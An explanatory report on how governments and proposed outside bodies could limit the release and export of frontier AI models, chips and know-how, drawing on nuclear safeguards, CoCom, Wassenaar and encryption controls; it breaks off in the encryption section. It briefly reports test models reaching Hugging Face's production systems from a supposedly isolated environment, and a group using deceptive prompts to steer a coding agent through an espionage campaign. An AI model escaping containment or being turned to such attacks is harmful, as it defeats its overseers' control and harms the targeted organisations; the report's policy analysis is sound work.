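# Outside bodies that limit how fast AI capabilities are released or exported

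## What does it mean for an outside body to pace the flow of AI capabilities?

A small number of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Their capabilities spread when a company sells access to a model over the internet or publishes it for anyone to download, when a chip maker ships processors that others use to build their own models, and when engineers change jobs. Pacing this flow means deliberately limiting its speed. Developers do this themselves when they delay a model's release for more testing. The US government has done it from outside since 2022, first by restricting exports of advanced AI chips and then, in June 2026, by restricting access to two finished models. Researchers have also proposed new bodies, some international, that would help decide how fast capabilities may leave the companies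 that develop them.

### Development, release and export

An outside body can slow a model's development, release or export. Development is training and refining the model inside the company. Release is the point at which people outside the company can first use it. Export is transferring the model, or the means to build one, to another country or to a foreign person.

Much of the current debate concerns development. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded with *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that uses "pacing the frontier" to mean moderating when companies in a jurisdiction develop AIs above a specified capability level. Its measures therefore apply inside companies, for instance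 by limiting the share of computing power that may go to research.

A limit on outflow applies later and governs only when people outside the company get a model. The developer may still train as fast as it likes and use the result in-house, so the limit doesn't cover failures during internal testing. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing in what it believed was an isolated environment reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that regulators concentrate on the terms of public release and pay too little attention to how developers run their models, which is where this failure occurred.

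A developer that publishes a model for download releases and exports it at the same time, because people in almost every country can download it. An export limit in one country can also slow development in another. Moonshot, a Beijing developer, rents much of its computing power abroad. It expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all of that supply, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The AI Futures Project also sees an effect in the other direction, because slower development in the United States would leave Chinese companies with weaker American models to copy or steal from.

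### What passes, and where someone could stop it

AI capabilities leave a developer or supplier as model weights, hosted access, compute or know-how. An outside body's options depend heavily on which of these it is trying to control.

| What passes | Can anyone count it? | Can the supplier undo the transfer? | Where could a gatekeeper stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Poorly: one copy becomes many at almost no cost | No, once others hold copies | At the developer, before publication or delivery |
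| Hosted access | Yes: accounts, queries, volume of use | Yes for future use, no for what users have already taken from the outputs | At the company that runs the model |
| Compute | Yes: chips are physical objects, and providers can meter rented processing | Rented: yes. Sold: only by getting the chips back | At chip makers, exporters and data-centre operators |
| Know-how | Hardly | No | At the employer, and only in part |

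Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the product is a file that anyone with a copy and enough chips can run. A model is called open-weight when its developer publishes that file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that nobody can reverse this step, because anyone who has already downloaded the model can keep it, change it and pass it on. Hosting sites can take the model down, which stops casual users but doesn't remove existing copies. If the developer later corrects a flaw, it cannot make anyone adopt the new version. An outside body that wants a say over open weights must therefore have it before publication. Even then it has no control over theft, though no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed up to December 2025.

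With hosted access, the model file stays on the provider's computers, and users send requests and receive only the answers. The provider can repair the model for everyone at once, close an account, or switch the model off altogether, as Anthropic, a leading US developer, did in June 2026. The Commerce Department had ordered it to obtain licences before any foreign person used two of its models, and Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice.

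Users can copy some of a hosted model's capability from its answers alone. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and so gains part of the teacher's ability without holding its weights. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's architecture. Closing an account stops further copying but doesn't undo what a student model has already learned, so hosted access is only partly reversible.

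Compute is the processing power of AI chips, whether a customer buys the chips or rents time on them. It is the easiest of the four to police. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why: outsiders can detect large concentrations of chips, suppliers can withhold them, anyone can measure their speed in operations per second, and a few companies control the critical steps of their manufacture. A chip, unlike a file or an idea, can also be in only one data centre at a time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that if governments could locate nearly all AI chips and verify how they were being used, they could be confident that nobody was running a dangerous project in secret. It also cautions that the kinds of hardware that matter may change.

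Buyers keep the chips they have bought, but a fixed stock of chips matters less over time. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months between 2010 and early 2023. At a similar rate, the chips bought in one year would supply a smaller share of the compute needed for the next year's largest training run. Rented compute raises a different problem, because a company can use chips that stay in another country. A US rule of November 2026 therefore covers data centres. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), operators that begin supplying large amounts of advanced computing power to companies with headquarters in China must obtain a licence, even if their chips arrived lawfully.

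Compute and distillation matter at different stages of building a model, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Pretraining, the long first run that gives a model its basic capabilities, needs enormous computing power, so limits on remote compute affect this stage. Post-training refines the model for particular tasks, and distillation from a rival model's outputs is more immediately useful at this stage. A body that controlled only compute or only distillation would leave the other open.

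Know-how, which includes published methods, code, and the experience of people who have trained large models, is the hardest to control. Employers can require their staff to keep secrets, but inspectors can't measure what an engineer remembers. Woodward and Rogoyski recall the 1990s, when the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. They expect the movement of AI specialists between countries to weaken controls on AI in a similar way.

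### The forms a limit can take

The bluntest limit is refusal. From 2022 until January 2026, the US Commerce Department applied a presumption of denial to exports of high-end AI chips to China. Exporters could apply for a licence, but *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) notes that they were unlikely to receive one.

A delay postpones a transfer without preventing it. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the US government up to 30 days with certain models before passing them to other trusted partners. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) stresses that the arrangement is voluntary. The length of the period was negotiated. A rejected draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

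An outside body can pace the flow by setting a ceiling on how much may pass. When the Commerce Department relaxed its policy on chips for China in January 2026, it limited the total computing power exported under a licence to half of what the seller had shipped to American customers in the same type of chip (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). A seller that had shipped 100,000 chips of one type in the US could therefore export up to 50,000 of them.

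Staged access means releasing a capability to successively larger groups. Early users can find faults before many people are exposed to them. In late June 2026, the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use the more specialised of the two Anthropic models without a licence, while the public had no access to it.

The type of limit has to suit what is being released or exported. A cap works for chips and hosted access, where someone can keep count. It makes little sense for model weights, because anyone with one copy can make more, so a body that wants to restrict them must refuse, delay or stage the release. If the last stage is publishing the weights, the developer can stop the release before that stage but not after it.

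### Who counts as a third party

A third party is any body other than the developer, supplier or recipient. An independent licensing agency or an international inspectorate would qualify, as does a government that controls what a company can supply to foreign customers. Anthropic is not acting as a third party when it blocks accounts that it suspects of distillation, because it is a supplier protecting its own product. A third party is useful because it can base its decisions on how dangerous a transfer is, which the buyer and seller both have reasons to ignore.

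Governments fit the definition of an outside body more easily than they serve the purpose of having one, because a government can gain from the sales it licenses, which gives it a reason to approve them. The January 2026 change opened the Chinese market to chips such as Nvidia's H200, and the US government takes a 25 per cent cut, according to Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

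Competition with the recipient, by contrast, pushes limits to be tighter than the danger warrants. Even within one rule, this motive can be hard to separate from concern about danger. The Commerce Department gives national security as the purpose of its January conditions on chip exports (Federal Register, 2026). One condition fits that purpose closely, requiring exporters to affirm that the chips are not for military use or for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Two others require that the exports take no manufacturing capacity from American customers and stay below half of American sales. These protect the American chip supply and the American lead, whether or not the chips are dangerous.

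Under the June 2026 order, the US government is also a recipient, because it sees the models before anyone else outside the developer. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had completed the framework for testing them in August but had not published it. Outsiders therefore could not tell which interest had decided a given case. Governments will still be the main third parties, because a company can ignore almost anyone else who asks it to wait. Their mixed interests are a strong argument for published criteria that others can check.

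### Why limit the outflow, and why not

Misuse is the most common reason to limit the release or export of AI capabilities. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used deceptive prompts to make the company's coding agent carry out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Such use is harder to prevent with open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. For that reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the problem as international.

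Defenders benefit from extra time. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. If the makers of that software get such a model a month before attackers do, they can use the month to fix vulnerabilities.

Governments also want to stay ahead of rivals. The US chip controls aim to slow adversaries' technological progress, especially in military capability. This reason applies even if the recipient would not use the technology recklessly, so it is hard to reconcile with the idea of an impartial gatekeeper.

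However, pacing also means that people get some useful applications late or not at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites examples such as adapting open-weight models to minority languages that commercial developers neglect, or to medical note-taking. Outside researchers who can examine a model may also find flaws that its maker missed.

Limits can also concentrate power, since they leave capabilities with whoever already has them. The review process may concentrate it further. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objects that large companies had read the unpublished White House framework while open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview.

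Countries with no frontier developer of their own depend on those that have one. After the June 2026 withdrawal, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Such countries may pay for alternatives, as Europe did with its Galileo satellites because the United States could deny it the GPS signal. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) expects many users with less money to turn to cheaper options such as smuggled chips, offshore providers and unapproved tools if restrictions come without a supervised alternative. Regulators would then know less about who is using AI and for what.

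## How did nuclear suppliers attach conditions to what they transferred?

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear energy after 1945, because plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. The first plan, proposed in 1946, would have given all the dangerous work to an international authority. After it failed, supplier countries gradually built a looser system in which countries own their nuclear industries but accept conditions on what they import.

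### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

The US government published the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March 1946. Much of the thinking came from Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. The committee considered a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and send inspectors to check national plants. It concluded that such inspection "holds no promise of adequate security" (*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Atomic Archive). A country that owned the plants could switch them to making weapons whenever it decided to break the treaty.

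The committee therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the plants that produced bomb material, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Countries could do other research and build the safer kinds of power reactor under licence. The committee expected the line between dangerous and safe activities to move, so the Authority would keep reviewing it.

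Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, took a revised version to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He explained in *The Baruch Plan* (1946) that ownership would make inspection easier. Because only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, anyone else found running one would be breaking the rules, and inspectors wouldn't have to work out what the plant was for.

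Baruch also wanted penalties that no country could block. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a punishment, and he proposed removing that veto for atomic violations. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might produce a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

Western delegates worked out the details during 1947, and their version included a form of pacing. The agency would set quotas for uranium mining in every country and for later steps in fuel production, according to *A forerunner of the NPT?*, a memoir by Goldschmidt, the French delegation's scientific adviser.

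The Soviet Union objected to losing its veto and to the order of the plan's steps. The Authority would start by surveying the world's uranium, which would bring foreign staff into Soviet territory, while the United States kept its bombs until the last stage. The Soviet Union relied on keeping the locations of its factories and bases secret to protect them from an American atomic attack. It proposed reversing the order, so that countries would start by banning the bomb and destroying existing ones within three months, and each would police itself. The United States was relying on its few bombs to offset larger Soviet armies in Europe and refused to disarm on those terms.

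The Commission adopted the American principles on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect. In May 1948, after more than 200 meetings, the Commission reported that it was deadlocked.

Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Soviet archives, recounts that Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up American weapons either. Goldschmidt considers a Soviet proposal of June 1947 more of a missed chance. It left plants in national hands under international inspection and resembled the treaty that countries signed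 two decades later. If Gromyko was right about Stalin, that proposal would not have stopped the Soviet bomb.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 closed the United States' nuclear programme to its allies and ended its wartime collaboration with Britain. In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to make its own weapons. Goldschmidt argues that the law encouraged other countries to build independent programmes. During the 1950s the United States began supplying reactors and fuel in return for a promise of peaceful use, and suppliers needed a way to check that promise.

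### Safeguards that follow the supplied item

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is now a model for some proposed international AI bodies. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. These checks, known as safeguards, combine accounting and physical inspection, but the agency doesn't run its members' reactors. The early rules appear in the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968), usually known as INFCIRC/66.

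Safeguards under INFCIRC/66 begin with a particular transfer or project. A supplier and a recipient can ask the IAEA to check the items that pass between them. The recipient then signs an agreement with the IAEA, promising not to use those items for any military purpose and accepting inspection. A country may also volunteer some of its own activities for safeguards.

The obligation then extends from the supplied item to what the recipient makes with it. Suppose a country imports a reactor under safeguards and fuels it with uranium from its own mines. That uranium comes under safeguards because it is in a safeguarded reactor, and so does the plutonium that forms in the fuel. If the country moves the plutonium to a second reactor it built itself, safeguards also cover new material the plutonium helps produce there. If safeguarded material supplies less than 30 per cent of the fissionable isotopes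 in that second reactor, safeguards cover only the matching fraction of the new material.

Each country keeps accounts of its safeguarded material and reports regularly to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they can count, weigh and sample. The rules limit how often they may come, using a unit called the effective kilogram, which gives more weight to material that is closer to weapons use. For plutonium, it equals the actual weight. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, the share of the uranium that consists of the isotopes reactors and bombs can use most readily:

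- 100 kg of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, a typical reactor fuel, counts as 100 × 0.04² = 0.16 effective kilograms.
- 100 kg enriched to 90 per cent, which is suitable for weapons, counts as 100 × 0.9² = 81 effective kilograms.

A reactor with no more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material gets no routine inspections. If it has more than 60 effective kilograms, inspectors have a right of access at all times. A country may also ask to exempt small stocks from safeguards altogether, such as up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

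Before safeguarded material may go to another country, the IAEA must normally be satisfied that equivalent checks will apply there or that the material is returning to its original supplier. The IAEA has less power inside the recipient country. It can ask a government to stop building or operating a plant only if the agency's Board of Governors explicitly decides to, and its inspectors may not give orders to the plant's staff.

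This approach is weak because it covers only the listed items and what comes from them. A country could import a safeguarded reactor for electricity and build an uninspected one next to it for weapons. Some older transfers had no inspection at all. India's 1974 nuclear test used material from a research reactor that Canada had supplied on written conditions, as Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Safeguards* recounts. India had promised peaceful use, and it said it had kept the promise because the test was a "peaceful" explosion.

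### From supplied items to whole countries

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. It divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which had tested a bomb before 1967, and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article III.1 requires the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept full-scope, or comprehensive, safeguards, which cover all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, including material they produced themselves. For example, the IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, in force since May 1974, applies these safeguards to Iran.

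Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars members from providing nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under safeguards. It also bars them from providing such a state with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing the material from which bombs can be made, unless the nuclear material passing through the equipment will be under safeguards.

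The NPT doesn't list the equipment that requires safeguards, so suppliers could interpret its wording in their own favour. A company could lose an order for a component because its own government required safeguards and a competitor's government did not. In 1971 a group of supplier countries began meeting under the Swiss official Claude Zangger to agree on a common interpretation. The group, known as the Zangger Committee, published its first list in 1974. It became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. A recipient outside the NPT must also promise not to use the item for a nuclear explosive and to pass it on only under the same conditions.

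After the Indian test, suppliers saw that they needed to go further and to include France, an important exporter that had not joined the NPT. Seven countries, among them the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London in 1975, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) grew out of these talks. Its guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1978, added rules on protecting material from theft and on transfers of technology. Members were also to show restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can produce bomb material directly. The guidelines are political commitments, and each member applies them through its own export licences. The group decides by consensus, so one member can block a change, but nobody can force a member to refuse an export.

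Until 1992 the guidelines allowed a supplier to sell a reactor to a country outside the NPT as long as that reactor was under safeguards. The United States had made full-scope safeguards a condition of its own major nuclear exports in 1978, but buyers could turn to less demanding suppliers. In 1992 the NSG adopted the condition for all its members. To receive trigger-list items, a country without recognised nuclear-weapon status now had to put all its nuclear activities under safeguards, which gave suppliers influence over plants they had neither built nor fuelled. There were narrow exceptions, such as urgent safety needs and contracts already in force.

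Full-scope safeguards still depended on what a country declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. After that programme was discovered, and after later events in North Korea, the IAEA concluded that inspectors also had to look for undeclared material and activities. In May 1997 its Board approved a model Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider legal powers to do so, but only in countries that accept it.

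### The exemption for India

India has never joined the NPT, and it tested more nuclear weapons in 1998. It would not open its military plants to inspectors, so the 1992 condition shut it out of most nuclear trade. In September 2008, after a campaign led by the United States, the NSG exempted India from the condition. Members could then supply India's civilian facilities if those facilities were under IAEA safeguards.

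In return, India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and to place the civilian ones under permanent safeguards, including 14 of the 22 power reactors it then had in operation or under construction. It also promised to continue its voluntary moratorium on testing, sign an Additional Protocol and follow the NSG's export guidelines. Supporters, including the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, argued that decades of isolation had not stopped the Indian weapons programme. They said the exemption would at least put more Indian reactors under inspection and bring a country with a good record of not exporting weapons technology closer to the rules. They also pointed to India's need for electricity from sources other than coal.

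Critics replied that the exemption gave India the main commercial benefit of the NPT without its main obligation. Other countries had given up the option of nuclear weapons partly for access to this trade, and Pakistan could ask for the same treatment. Critics also worried that if India could run its civilian reactors on imported fuel, it could keep more of its limited domestic uranium for bombs, even if inspectors accounted for every imported kilogram. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for tighter terms, including an automatic end to trade after another test, but the final text provides for consultations instead.

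The supporters were right that more reactors would come under inspection, but safeguards on imports can't limit what a country does with its own uranium. The old full-scope condition dealt with this by covering all of a country's nuclear material, and the NSG waived it for India. The decision also showed how much a group of suppliers depends on what its most powerful members want. Several of them expected to sell India reactors or fuel.

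### Consent rights

A country under full-scope safeguards may still enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used fuel as long as inspectors can watch, even though both steps bring it closer to a bomb. Some suppliers therefore keep consent rights, which give them a say over what recipients do with their exports after delivery.

Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, which Congress tightened in 1978, requires the US and the recipient country to have a cooperation agreement before major nuclear exports can begin. In the agreement, the recipient must promise not to pass American material or equipment to anyone else without US consent. It also needs US approval to enrich the material, change its form or reprocess it, which means chemically separating the plutonium and uranium in used fuel. These consent requirements also cover material that comes out of American-supplied reactors, even if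 the fuel came from another country.

The United States has used its right to approve reprocessing in different ways. Deciding each request separately gives it the most control but makes it hard for a foreign utility to plan a plant that will run for decades. Under its 1988 agreement with Japan, it gave long-term advance approval for reprocessing at agreed facilities. In 2009, the United Arab Emirates instead agreed not to enrich or reprocess on its territory.

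Australia, which has large uranium reserves but no nuclear power plants, sells uranium only to countries that have signed a bilateral agreement with it. These agreements add conditions to the IAEA's safeguards, according to ASNO, the Australian safeguards office, and they also bind nuclear-weapon states. A US regulation, the NRC's *§ 40.56 Restrictions on the use of Australian-obligated source material*, bars any military use of this material, although the NPT permits the United States to have nuclear weapons.

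One batch of uranium may carry conditions from several countries, because each step of fuel production can take place in a different country. *Appendix C*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), gives the example of a Japanese utility that buys Australian uranium, has it converted to a gas in Canada and enriched in France, makes it into fuel in Japan, and sends the used fuel to Britain for reprocessing. Such a utility may need approval from more than one government for the same shipment.

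### A public body in every contract

Consent rights belong to a supplier's government, which has its own commercial and political interests. The Euratom Supply Agency is closer to a third party because it stands between the buyer and the seller. It serves the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which six countries founded by treaty in 1957 and which now includes all EU members. The European Commission supervises the Agency and can veto its decisions.

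Article 52 of the Euratom Treaty gives the Euratom Supply Agency a right of option, which lets it buy nuclear material produced inside the Community before the producer may offer it elsewhere. The Agency also has the exclusive right to conclude contracts for the supply of ores, source materials and special fissile materials from inside or outside the Community, so a power company cannot validly buy uranium unless the Agency also signs the contract.

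Companies usually negotiate the price and quantity, then send the contract to the Agency, which concludes it by signing it. The Agency rarely needs to buy anything itself, but it can refuse a contract. The treaty's drafters wanted European users to have regular and equal access to nuclear fuel, so the Agency's main concern has been security of supply. In the 1990s it used its position to limit how much uranium European buyers took from the former Soviet Union, because it feared that they would become too dependent on one source. It did this without any finding that the uranium itself was dangerous. An outside body can impose this kind of ceiling only if transactions need its approval.

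### Following an obligation through a mixture

Processing plants mix uranium from many mines, and after that nobody can tell which atoms came from which supplier. Suppliers therefore attach their conditions to quantities of material. Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality* compares this to a bank account, where depositors expect to get their money back but not the same notes and coins. Material that carries a supplier's conditions is called obligated material, and it is tracked under two accounting rules.

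Under the equivalence principle, when obligated material can no longer be distinguished from other material, the plant designates an equal quantity of the same material as obligated. It can't substitute a less valuable material, such as natural uranium for enriched uranium. When a plant processes a mixture of obligated and other material, or a reactor irradiates it, the proportionality principle requires the obligated share of the product to equal the obligated share of the mixture.

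Suppose a plant mixes 60 kg of natural uranium that carries Australian conditions with 40 kg of natural uranium that carries none. The obligated share is

60 ÷ (60 + 40) = 0.6, or 60 per cent.

If the plant turns the 100 kg into 10 kg of enriched uranium and 90 kg of depleted uranium, then 6 kg of the enriched uranium and 54 kg of the depleted uranium carry Australian conditions. If a reactor later turns some of the enriched uranium into 100 g of plutonium, 60 g of that plutonium also carries Australian conditions, even though Australia never exported any plutonium.

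The IAEA's rules for blending, which its Board approved in 1968, are stricter in some cases. They depend on how much uranium-235, the useful isotope, each part contributes. The table applies them to 60 kg of safeguarded and 40 kg of unsafeguarded uranium, mixed in a plant that is not under safeguards.

| Safeguarded part (60 kg) | Unsafeguarded part (40 kg) | Uranium-235 from the safeguarded part | Amount that stays under safeguards |
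|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched to 4% | Enriched to 4% | 60% | 60 kg |
| Enriched to 4% | Natural (0.71%) | 89% | All 100 kg |
| Natural (0.71%) | Enriched to 4% | 21% | About 21 kg |

When both parts are equally enriched, safeguards cover a share of the blend proportional to the safeguarded part. In the second row, the safeguarded part has made the other part more useful and supplies at least 30 per cent of the uranium-235, so safeguards cover the whole blend. Otherwise a country could use imported enriched uranium to improve its own uninspected stock. In the third row, the safeguarded part supplies less than 30 per cent, so safeguards need to cover only enough of the blend to contain as much uranium-235 as the original 60 kg did.

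IAEA safeguards under INFCIRC/66 end when a reactor has consumed the material or when it has become too diluted or too difficult to recover for nuclear use. They can also end if the material returns unimproved to its original supplier, or if the country puts an equivalent amount of other material under safeguards in its place. Australia's bilateral agreements use a similar test of whether anyone can still recover the material for nuclear use. INFCIRC/66 also allows safeguards to lapse when the agreement behind them expires. It calls it "desirable" for agreements to keep covering material that recipients have produced, but does not require this.

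These accounts show whether a country has kept a quantity of uranium equal to its Australian imports in peaceful use. Some Australians object that this can't guarantee that no Australian atom ends up in a weapon. DFAT's *Safeguards on Australian uranium exports* dismisses this concern as unrealistic, and it is right that an atom's origin makes no difference to a bomb. However, the accounts can't show whether the imports allowed the country to use more of its own uranium for weapons, which was the critics' objection to the Indian exemption.

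Tracking also requires the recipient to report in enough detail. Australia lifted its ban on uranium sales to India in 2011 and signed a cooperation agreement in 2014, but exports could not begin because the two governments disagreed over reporting. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said it took nearly two years of intensive talks to settle the remaining differences, according to The Tribune's *Why did Australia wait over a decade to supply uranium to India*. The two countries signed the final arrangement in July 2026.

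## How did Cold War suppliers and the narcotics treaties limit what crossed borders?

Under the nuclear trigger list, suppliers could sell to most countries that accepted safeguards. Two older systems limited which goods could cross borders or in what quantity. From 1950 to 1994, a committee of Western governments decided item by item what the Soviet bloc could buy, and any member could block a sale. The narcotics treaties of 1931 and 1961 let every country import morphine and similar drugs, up to a yearly total that an international board examines.

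### CoCom's lists and vetoes

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in August 1949. Later that year the United States, Britain and France secretly agreed to coordinate their embargoes on communist countries, and the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in early 1950. It grew to 17 members, made up of most of NATO plus Japan and Australia. CoCom was based on a "gentlemen's agreement" rather than a treaty, and each member carried out the committee's decisions through its own export licences.

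CoCom's members kept three lists: one for nuclear equipment, one for weapons, and the Industrial List, which covered goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers, semiconductors and machine tools. An entry usually included a technical limit, so that a government could license a slow computer but not a fast one. Members revised the lists every few years, by unanimous agreement. As Western products improved, they raised some of the limits, so the controls delayed some sales to the Soviet bloc until Western customers were already replacing the same machines.

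A company that wanted to sell a listed item applied to its own government. If that government supported the sale, it asked CoCom for an exception, which any other member could block. For some less sensitive items, a government could approve the sale itself and inform the other members. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States refused nearly all exceptions for Soviet buyers for most of the next decade.

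The veto made the embargo strict, but it also let each member block its competitors' sales. European governments complained that the United States delayed their companies' deals while approving similar American exports. European products that contained American parts could also need an American re-export licence, which gave the United States a second way to hold up a sale. President Carter's administration at first refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet Union, but later allowed it. Some allies then suspected that the administration had discouraged their companies from such deals so that an American company could get the business.

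CoCom could do little about violations. It had only 14 staff in the 1980s and could not inspect or fine companies. Under a 1951 law, the United States could cut aid to allies that traded strategic goods with communist countries, but this threat mattered less as Western Europe and Japan grew richer.

Soviet intelligence services also evaded the embargo by setting up front companies and routing purchases through countries with weaker controls. One advanced American computer, a VAX 11/782, travelled through South Africa, West Germany and Sweden before US authorities intervened. In 1982 the CIA estimated that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 70 per cent of the militarily relevant Western technology that the Soviet Union acquired. But smuggled machines were less useful than ones bought openly, because their users couldn't ask the manufacturer for help and often had unreliable manuals.

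### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, supplied eight computer-controlled milling machines to the Soviet Union. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied their control systems. The machines could shape large ship propellers very precisely, and a smoother propeller makes a submarine harder to hear. CoCom's rules prohibited the sale, but Toshiba Machine obtained Japanese export approval by describing the machines as a simpler type that the rules allowed.

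CoCom learned of the sale in December 1985 from a letter by an employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and at first accepted its denials. The United States kept pressing, and in 1987 Japanese police arrested two of the company's executives. A Tokyo court later fined the company and gave the executives suspended prison sentences.

The political consequences were much larger than the fine. The chairman and the president of Toshiba, the parent company, resigned, and Japan increased its penalties for illegal exports. In 1988 the US Congress imposed a three-year ban on imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, and on most government purchases from Toshiba itself. While investigating Kongsberg's part, Norwegian police found that the French company Forest-Liné had sold the Soviet Union tens of millions of dollars'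 worth of milling machinery for making aircraft fuselages and turbine blades.

US officials maintained that the machines had made Soviet submarines much harder to detect. It's hard to tell how much the machines contributed, because the submarines had started becoming quieter before they arrived. It's clearer that the controls failed. CoCom's members could veto only the sales that a government reported to them, and the Japanese government relied on the seller's description. The committee couldn't check what had reached the shipyard, so the violation came to light only because someone involved in the trade reported it.

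### What changed under the Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's members removed many industrial goods from the lists after the Berlin Wall fell, and they dissolved the committee on 31 March 1994. Most kept their restrictions in national law while they negotiated a replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which they founded in July 1996. It now has 42 participating states, including Russia, and has no designated group of target countries.

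The participants still agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but each decides alone whether to license a sale, and none can veto another's export. Instead, they exchange information, including reports every six months on deliveries of major weapons to countries outside the arrangement and notices of refused licences for listed dual-use goods. If a state approves a sale of certain sensitive goods after another state has refused essentially the same sale, it is supposed to inform the others within 60 days. This can embarrass a government that undercuts its partners, but the goods may already have left by then.

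Any one participant can still block a change to the Wassenaar lists, even if all the others support it, because changes require consensus. During 2022 and 2023, Russia objected to proposed controls on new technologies, including quantum computers. Spain introduced its own controls on quantum computers, the Netherlands on chip-making equipment and the United States on AI chips, and countries such as Britain and Canada adopted matching rules on some technologies in 2024. Governments that support a blocked restriction have to coordinate outside Wassenaar, whereas under CoCom a single member could block a sale that all the others supported.

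Controls on software have been especially hard to write. In December 2013 the participants added controls on "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's protections, to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. Security researchers and technology companies objected that the wording also covered the tools and information they exchange to find and fix vulnerabilities. The participants later exempted some of this work.

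### The limits on encryption

The United States had already had a longer dispute in the 1990s over its export controls on strong encryption software. Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a secret number that the recipient needs to read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, but each extra bit in the key doubles the number to try. Under a 1992 arrangement with software makers, the US government gave quick export approval to mass-market products that used certain methods with keys of up to 40 bits. It usually refused products with longer keys, but made exceptions for customers such as banks.

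The table shows how long it would take to try every key on equipment that tests a billion keys a second.

| Key length | Number of possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years |

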